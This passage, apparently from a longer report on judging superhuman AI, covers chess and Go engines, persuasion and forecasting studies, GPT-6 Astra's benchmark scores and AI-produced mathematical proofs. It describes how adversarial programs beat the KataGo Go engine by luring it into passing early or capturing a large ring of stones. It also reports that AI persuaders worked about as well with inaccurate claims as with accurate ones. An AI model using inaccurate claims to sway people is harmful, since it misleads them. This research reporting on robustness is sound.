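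Marking a model's work against that of professionals doesn't show how much better the model is. GDPval makes this comparison across 44 occupations, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the time. Even a model that won every comparison might be only slightly better than the professionals. If the judges are human, they may also fail to recognise work that is much better than their own. For example, an experienced lawyer might reject an excellent argument because it looks like a mistake.

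There are three main alternatives. One is to use problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. It might take years to find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number, but any computer can check the answer in a moment. Computers can also check mathematical proofs written in a formal language, including proofs of statements that no human has proved. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes CritPt, a set of 71 research-level physics problems whose answers a machine can verify. More than 50 physicists helped develop it. Automatic marking removes the need for a human judge, but a fixed set of problems still has a top score. Unsolved problems don't have this drawback, but many are in mathematics and computing, and there is no comparable way to check a peace plan or a theory of history.

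Contests are another option, because the winner is clear even if nobody understands the winning move. They also have no top score. Suppose machine A wins ten games for every one it loses against the best human, and machine B does the same against A. On the Elo rating system used in chess, a ten-to-one record is worth a 400-point lead, so B is rated 800 points above the best human without having played a human. This assumes that skill at beating machines carries over to beating people, which may not hold if B wins by exploiting a weakness peculiar to A.

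Finally, we can look at results in the world, such as whether patients recover or a forecast comes true. This is the most direct evidence, but it is slow to collect and often unclear. If one in ten drugs designed by the best human team works, and one in five designed by an AI system does, a study would need about 200 drugs from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Each drug could take years to test.

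Morris and colleagues prefer to test systems on tasks that people value in real life, and accept that complex, open-ended tasks are difficult to turn into tests. They also argue that a system should count as an AGI once it has demonstrated the required ability, even if nobody has deployed it. These two principles can conflict for superintelligence. In economics, for instance, people may be unable to tell whether a system's plan is better than the best human one until a government has tried it.

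## Programs that surpass every human in one field

Board games have undisputed results, so they provide the clearest evidence that a machine can do better than every human at something difficult.

### Chess and Go

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and evaluated them using rules its engineers had written with advice from grandmasters. This approach did not work for Go, because nobody could write good rules for evaluating a Go position. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

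AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. It started with the rules and learned by self-play:

1. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win. At first these numbers are worthless.
2. Before each move, a search uses the numbers to explore possible continuations, and spends most of its steps on the ones that look best.
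3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's preferences, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 10%. The search explores both, finds that the second leads to better positions, and uses 500 of its 800 steps on it. Training then raises the second move's probability towards 500/800, or 62.5%. The next search starts from these improved probabilities, so it produces better ones for the network to learn from.

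AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Critics complained that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish. Even so, AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength must have come from judging each position better.

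The same design also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with about 10^71 possible positions, compared with 10^47 for chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. The learning method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

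### How far ahead are the machines?

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If an opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human chess player, has a rating of about 2840, while Stockfish is rated around 3600 on lists of chess programs. If the gap is 770 points, Carlsen's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is 1/(1 + 10^(770/400)), or about 1.2%. In 100 games he could expect roughly one win or two draws, and would lose the rest. Carlsen has a similar lead over a good club player rated 2070.

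However, the human and computer ratings come from separate pools of players. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. To put both pools on one scale, people and programs would have to play each other regularly. Top players have hardly played serious games against the best programs on equal terms since 2006, when the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz. The figure of 770 is therefore a rough guess, but today's programs are certainly ahead of people, since they are far stronger than Deep Fritz was.

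### Beating KataGo with bad Go

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. Without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 search steps per move. Each step examines roughly one new position, and a professional can also consider dozens of positions, so speed alone doesn't explain KataGo's advantage.

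Yet a much weaker player can beat KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first adversary learned to lure KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule about passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. A second adversary exploited a more serious weakness: it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

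The second adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Human amateurs can beat this adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle. The adversary's 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so its rating would have to be about 620 points above KataGo's and also below an amateur's.

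One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but further training produced one that won 47% of games at 4,096 steps. Tseng's group later tested three defences against newly trained attackers:

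| Defence | How the new attackers did |
|---|---|
| More training on positions from known attacks | one won 91% of games at 512 steps with a different trick; a ring attack won 56% at 65,536 steps against a later version |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | ring attacks won 81% at 512 steps and 42% at 65,536 steps |
| A different type of neural network | ring attacks still worked |

The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that expose its mistakes.

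People who know the trick can beat KataGo, so it is not strictly better than every human at Go. It is superhuman against opponents who try to win by playing well. A professional who lost a ring this way would probably watch for it in the next game, but KataGo's network does not change between games, so the same trick keeps working. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but their result shows that a program can be superhuman on average and still play below amateur level in some situations.

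### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero's knowledge of chess consists of millions of numbers in a neural network, which nobody can read directly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the network's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas. They kept the ideas that seemed new to human chess and that another program could learn from examples.

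Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted a new set. All four improved. The sample is tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the result suggests that part of AlphaZero's superiority is knowledge that the best humans lacked but could learn. It also offers some hope for testing superhuman systems in other fields, because experts may understand ideas they could not have found themselves.

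### Headroom

In chess, unlike noughts and crosses, the best possible play is far better than the best human play. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces on the board, and in some of these the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. No human could find such a sequence. People had studied chess for centuries without knowing how far they were from perfect play, so human experts seeming very good at something is poor evidence that little improvement is possible.

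Long-range weather forecasting is limited because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather keep growing. If those errors doubled every two days, measuring the weather ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only 6.6 days. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15 days, after which forecasts become random. A superintelligence might get closer to that limit than we do, but it could not tell us whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

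Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that few real-world tasks resemble chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the remaining error in both tasks is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit.

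Narayanan and Kapoor also think we should compare AI with people who use AI, because our ability to use tools is part of human intelligence. By that standard, Stockfish is not superhuman at chess, since anyone who copies its moves plays just as well. This comparison is sensible if we want to know what people can achieve with the technology, but it is a poor test of whether a machine is more capable than a human, because the human may be contributing nothing. Strong players working with chess programs could once beat the programs alone, but a human partner now adds very little. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, uses this history as a parallel for how well their argument may hold up over time.

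In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects to the assumption that great intelligence would bring "virtual omnipotence". He also doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. An elephant's brain is far bigger than a mouse's, but it does not give elephants anything like human control over the world. Davis suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

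*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from MIRI, which researches the risks of advanced AI, objects that Bostrom never claims that intelligence can produce omnipotence. Whether or not Davis is fair to Bostrom, the definition of superintelligence only requires a system to be far better than humans, not omnipotent. A superintelligence could still be unable to predict next year's weather, since humans can't predict it either.

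Davis adds that making a machine faster only saves time. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do all the same things but takes ten times as long. This argument holds for solving a puzzle, but is less helpful when there is a time limit, as in most conversations.

### Persuasion in 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on 6,923 people in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

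The human persuaders had strong incentives, and most groups competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
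| 87 top performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual persuaders was reliably above the AI average.

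The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. Under these limits, the measured difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

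The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from writing more in the time available, and there is little sign that its arguments were better. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take nearly nine minutes, and a typical conversation had six turns. Davis is right that a debater could write as much given enough time, but the other person would not wait that long. The AI's advantage is closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to a better kind of thinking.

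In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

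These results are strong evidence that skilled humans are not near the limit of persuasiveness in short text conversations with strangers. They do not directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerned persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving a few pence to charity is hardly against a person's interests. The experiments also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which might have narrowed the gap. The results do not show whether AI would beat a salesperson face to face, or a friend whose advice someone already trusts.

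The AI's advantage also showed signs of a limit. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low agreement and 3.7 points among those who started with fairly high agreement. This may be partly because people who already agree with a policy have less room to move towards it.

### Forecasting in 2026

In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included the price of crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone, in under 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars.

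As Hindustan Times points out, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Better evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found in July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own set of questions.

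It is hard to show that one good forecaster is better than another. Suppose the information available supports a 70% chance of an event. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, which is almost as good. The difference between the two forecasters' scores would reach twice its random error only after more than 300 independent questions of this kind. The example also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since no forecaster with the same information could expect to score better than 0.21.

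But more information can lower that limit, and AI has an obvious advantage in gathering it. For one question, a forecasting system read Amharic election results in documents published by Ethiopia's election board. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should match the best human forecasters and then stop improving. AI should pull clearly ahead over the next few years if there is still a lot of room for improvement. The results so far cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Ordinary forecasters are well below the limit, because a 2015 study found that the best forecasters could look 300 days ahead as reliably as regular ones could look 60 days ahead.

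AI may also be weaker on harder types of question, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate, for example, how much a new policing policy would change the crime rate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that experts thought AI was still worse than top human forecasters at these questions. Conditional forecasts matter more to governments than most tournament questions do.

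### From one field to all of them

Chess and Go programs show that human ability is not a natural limit on what a machine can do. Judging a Go position takes something much more like human judgment than arithmetic does, and AlphaZero acquired it through experience. A sceptic might object that cars and calculators also outperform people, and nobody treats them as steps towards superintelligence, but neither has learned this kind of judgment. Anyone who claims that thinking cannot get better than human thinking has to explain why Go is an exception.

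Success at more games would be weak evidence that the same method could produce a machine that surpasses humans in every field. AlphaZero could learn from 44 million games because each one took little computation and ended with a definite result. Nobody can run 44 million clinical trials or peace negotiations, and a program working in fields like these could not quickly find out whether its ideas were good.

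The results in persuasion show smaller margins but are more relevant to superintelligence, because the persuaders were general-purpose language models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which can also write software and translate letters. The best forecasting systems and the striking mathematical results of 2026 rely on general-purpose models too. A single system that is superhuman in several fields is therefore easier to imagine than it was when each field needed its own program. To be superintelligent, it would still have to do well in the fields where current models are weak, and superhuman skill in mathematics does not guarantee the ability to run a hospital better than people do.

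If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is little room to outperform humans in enough important tasks, no system could meet Bostrom's 2014 definition. A better definition would require a large lead over humans only in fields where one is possible. To apply it, we would need to know how far human performance can be surpassed in each field, and in chess nobody knew this until machines had overtaken us.

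## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that general intelligence has arrived

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can write software, work on research mathematics and operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether the model qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

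Reporters judged the claim by different definitions. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used OpenAI's later definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model that could beat nearly everyone at written exams but couldn't do most people's jobs might meet the second definition and fail the first.

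The most widely quoted evidence was Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that OpenAI said the model "saturates". ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published its own results the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation called Astra a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols, work out how they behave, and plan a way through.

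The score depends on how few actions the player takes. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. If ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, the baseline is 35, and the six who failed don't affect it.

In its more favourable setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra therefore learns these games faster than a typical successful player. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning them faster even after machines could solve them. Because the baseline is a median, the result doesn't show whether Astra would beat the best players.

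People sometimes compare Astra's score with a human average of 48%. That figure comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI estimated it from the official records of people playing and gave no details of the calculation. It is compatible with ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games, because that is true of people as a group even though any one person may fail several. OpenAI gave the estimate alongside scores on the public games, whereas Astra's headline scores are for a separate set that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. Scores on the two sets aren't interchangeable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official result. The estimate suggests that the average person scores well below 100%, but it is too rough to support a claim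 that Astra is twice as good as a person.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes from one move to the next, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long.

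In the standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning switched off than with reasoning set to low. One possible explanation is that a model that can't reason privately has to write its reasoning in its notes, which the harness keeps.

The standard harness is the right one for comparing models, and Astra's 62.7% is a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. It is less clear whether the standard score or the Provider Adapter score is better evidence of generality. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where the model must decide for itself what to remember. However, we wouldn't test a person's intelligence by erasing her thoughts between moves. Moreover, the Provider Adapter relies on features that OpenAI already uses in its products for all kinds of work, and it wasn't designed around these puzzles.

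The answer would be different for a harness that contained hints about the games, because its designers would then have supplied some of the intelligence. Even without hints, a harness can greatly change a model's score. The Next Web reports that with a harness built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 30.2% to clearing every level.

I think 99.9% is the better measure of how well Astra learns a small, unfamiliar game in one sitting. The lower score is more relevant to jobs that last for weeks, where a model can't keep all its earlier reasoning and depends on its notes. Neither score measures general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks. The AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system adapts to new problems,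 which is only one part of AGI. He doubts there will ever be a single test for something general.

### High scores and low scores

Astra's results on other tests vary widely:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (tasks on a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional assignments with several steps) | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (specialist questions from many fields) | 57.2% |

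This table does not show how Astra's abilities compare with ours. Specialists wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and few people could answer many of them outside their own subject. Astra's score of 57.2% is lower than Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%, but it is probably far above what any individual could get.

The OSWorld figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test gives partial credit. If every task had ten steps, a model that completed seven steps of each would score 70% without finishing any task. OpenAI also used a version of the test that works without internet access.

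Most of these figures are OpenAI's own, and some figures on its launch page changed after publication. Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found five altered results, according to The Next Web. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, for instance, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI said most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

OpenAI has also tested Astra on errands and household planning. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. It scored 93.1% at finding the right kindergarten after a move. Users with relevant experience wrote the marking criteria. The report gives no score for people doing the same tasks, so we can't tell whether 80% is better or worse than an ordinary parent would score.

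### Always the first day at work

Learning over time is the clearest example of something ordinary people do better. Shortly before Astra's release, Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that working with current AI systems is like working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the remark.

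Astra can draw on far more information than an average office worker has on her first day. After three months, though, she has learned which client hates phone calls, which figures in the monthly report are usually wrong, and how her manager likes things done, and she has got better at the job through practice. Astra can keep notes during a long programming project and search its earlier work, much as a new recruit might read a file each morning. Those notes can record facts such as the client's dislike of phone calls, but they are a poor substitute for three months of practice.

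Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney go further, arguing in remarks quoted by The Week that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI is far better than us at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. They think we imagine a mind catching up with ours because the systems talk as we do. This uneven ability is a good reason to distrust any statement that AI is at, say, 90% of human intelligence. It is a weaker objection to AGI itself, because we can still ask whether a system matches people at each of a long list of tasks.

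The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to claims by Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI had reached the singularity, a point beyond which humans can't keep up with its progress. He complained that they had not defined what they meant. He also pointed to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. Rehiring is relevant evidence because employers see the whole job, including parts that no benchmark covers. But firms also rehire for other reasons, such as poor planning, and the AI models that replaced these workers were older than Astra.

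### Newer models

Other models overtook GPT-6 Astra within weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that by mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It ranked second on the index, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

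The order is different when people vote on anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the rankings for 23–29 November, in which Gemini 4 Carbon was first overall and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model than Claude Fable 5.2, was level with it within the margin of error. Most people's questions may be too easy to separate the two, or voters may be unable to tell when an answer is better. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

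The newer models remain uneven. On a test of working with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy on a single attempt must therefore lie between 62.5% and about 91%. It would be 62.5% if the model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, and about 91% if every question were equally hard, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. Even at 91%, an employer would have to check its work.

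### The autumn's mathematics

The most striking results of late 2026 came mainly from unreleased models. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal system, that it can. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing The Guardian, reports that the effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems.

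OpenAI supplied a written paper and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't match, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. By 20 November mathematicians thought the result seemed correct but had not fully examined it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

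OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a thin needle. The second is a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the AI's output on both so that experts could study it. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another Clay problem.

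On 10 November, five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI said they were satisfied with the Yang–Mills proof. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, states the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* appeared.

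Anthropic's results concern the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. The conjecture is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved it for at least 41.6% of the zeros. In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, and two outside experts looked at the paper. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says the company did not expect the same techniques to prove the whole hypothesis.

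On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how two tools confirmed that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs checked the steps. The first check deals with the main risk in a computer-checked proof, that it proves something slightly different from what people wanted. The certificate doesn't cover a more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

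These checks are strong evidence that the Riemann proof is correct, but they don't show what kind of ability produced it. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and he says Claude then made advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human fully understands the proof yet. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If mathematicians find such an idea among the 17 million lines, the proof will be evidence of thinking qualitatively better than ours.

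The Yang–Mills proof looks more like Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that if there had been ten Balabans, they would have finished the job by the 1990s. No such groundwork exists for the other half of the problem, which he guesses is "pretty far off".

### Whether Astra meets the definitions

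GDPval, OpenAI's own comparison of models with professionals, would have been the obvious test of whether Astra meets the definition in the company's charter, but OpenAI gave no GDPval score for the model (EconoTimes, 2026). The Next Web reports that in Artificial Analysis' early tests, Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor on long office tasks but about 80 points lower on a test weighted by economic value. An 80-point deficit means Astra would lose about 61% of comparisons with its predecessor. OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets its charter's definition, and Astra is unlikely to meet it because many jobs require physical work.

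ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learns as efficiently as a human, at least in small puzzle games. It has not shown that it can acquire the full range of human skills, and people acquire many of their most useful skills over months.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard. They gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories, and they do not accept search tools as a substitute. Unless Astra stores new memories in some other way, it would lose most of the ten points for that ability. It would probably score much higher than GPT-5's 57 overall, but it would not match a well-educated adult.

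So Astra fails one of these definitions and has not been shown to meet the other two. Brockman could fairly reply that it meets an easier one, since ChatGPT already counted as an "Emerging AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale in 2023.

Astra is easier to judge against Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because that definition requires a large lead over the best humans in practically every field. Astra may exceed the best mathematicians in some parts of mathematics. For example, it helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. Nobody has shown a similar lead in most other fields, so Astra is not a superintelligence by that definition.

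### Which comes first?

Astra and the unreleased models can do mathematics that the best humans had tried and failed to do, but they still learn a job less well than an ordinary employee. This doesn't fit the way people often picture AI progressing, in which it reaches the level of an ordinary person first, then an expert, and then superintelligence.

Suppose we score each ability so that an ordinary adult gets 50, the best human gets 100, and a score of 120 is far better than the best human. An imaginary system scores 130 in every field except learning on the job, where it scores 20. If AGI requires learning on the job, this system is not an AGI. It becomes one when that score reaches 50, and by then it is already far better than the best humans at everything else.

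The same weak ability then determines how soon the system becomes a superintelligence. If its score for learning on the job rises by ten points a year, it becomes an AGI after three years and is much better than the best humans at everything seven years after that. If a single discovery raises the score from 20 to 120, it becomes an AGI and a superintelligence at the same time. Bostrom's definition also allows a few exceptions, so someone who counted learning on the job as one of them would already call the system a superintelligence, even though it was not yet an AGI.

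This is a problem for the view that only AGI is grounded. Every healthy human brain learns from experience over months and years, which shows such learning is possible, yet the leading models of 2026 still can't do it well. Meanwhile, a mathematician working with Claude took about six weeks to produce a complete, verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no human brain had done before. The existence of the brain shows that a machine with human abilities is possible, but it has been a poor guide to which abilities engineers would build first.

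## AI systems that do AI research

Anthropic uses Claude to help develop the next version of Claude. Good and Chalmers argued that machines able to design better machines would soon far surpass human intelligence, but neither could test the argument. By late 2026, outside researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI speeds up AI research.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) distinguishes three ways AI could drive its own progress: improving AI software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more chips. Most of the debate concerns software, because a better algorithm can run on existing computers, while a chip factory takes years to build.

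### When a feedback loop speeds up

AI that improves AI is a positive feedback loop, but such loops don't always accelerate, as Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains. Better software makes research faster, while each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A simple model shows which effect is larger:

A = R^r

Here A is the quality of the software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of the same computers. R is all the research done so far, and r describes how much research improves the software. Another assumption of the model is that AI does all the research, so the rate of research is proportional to A.

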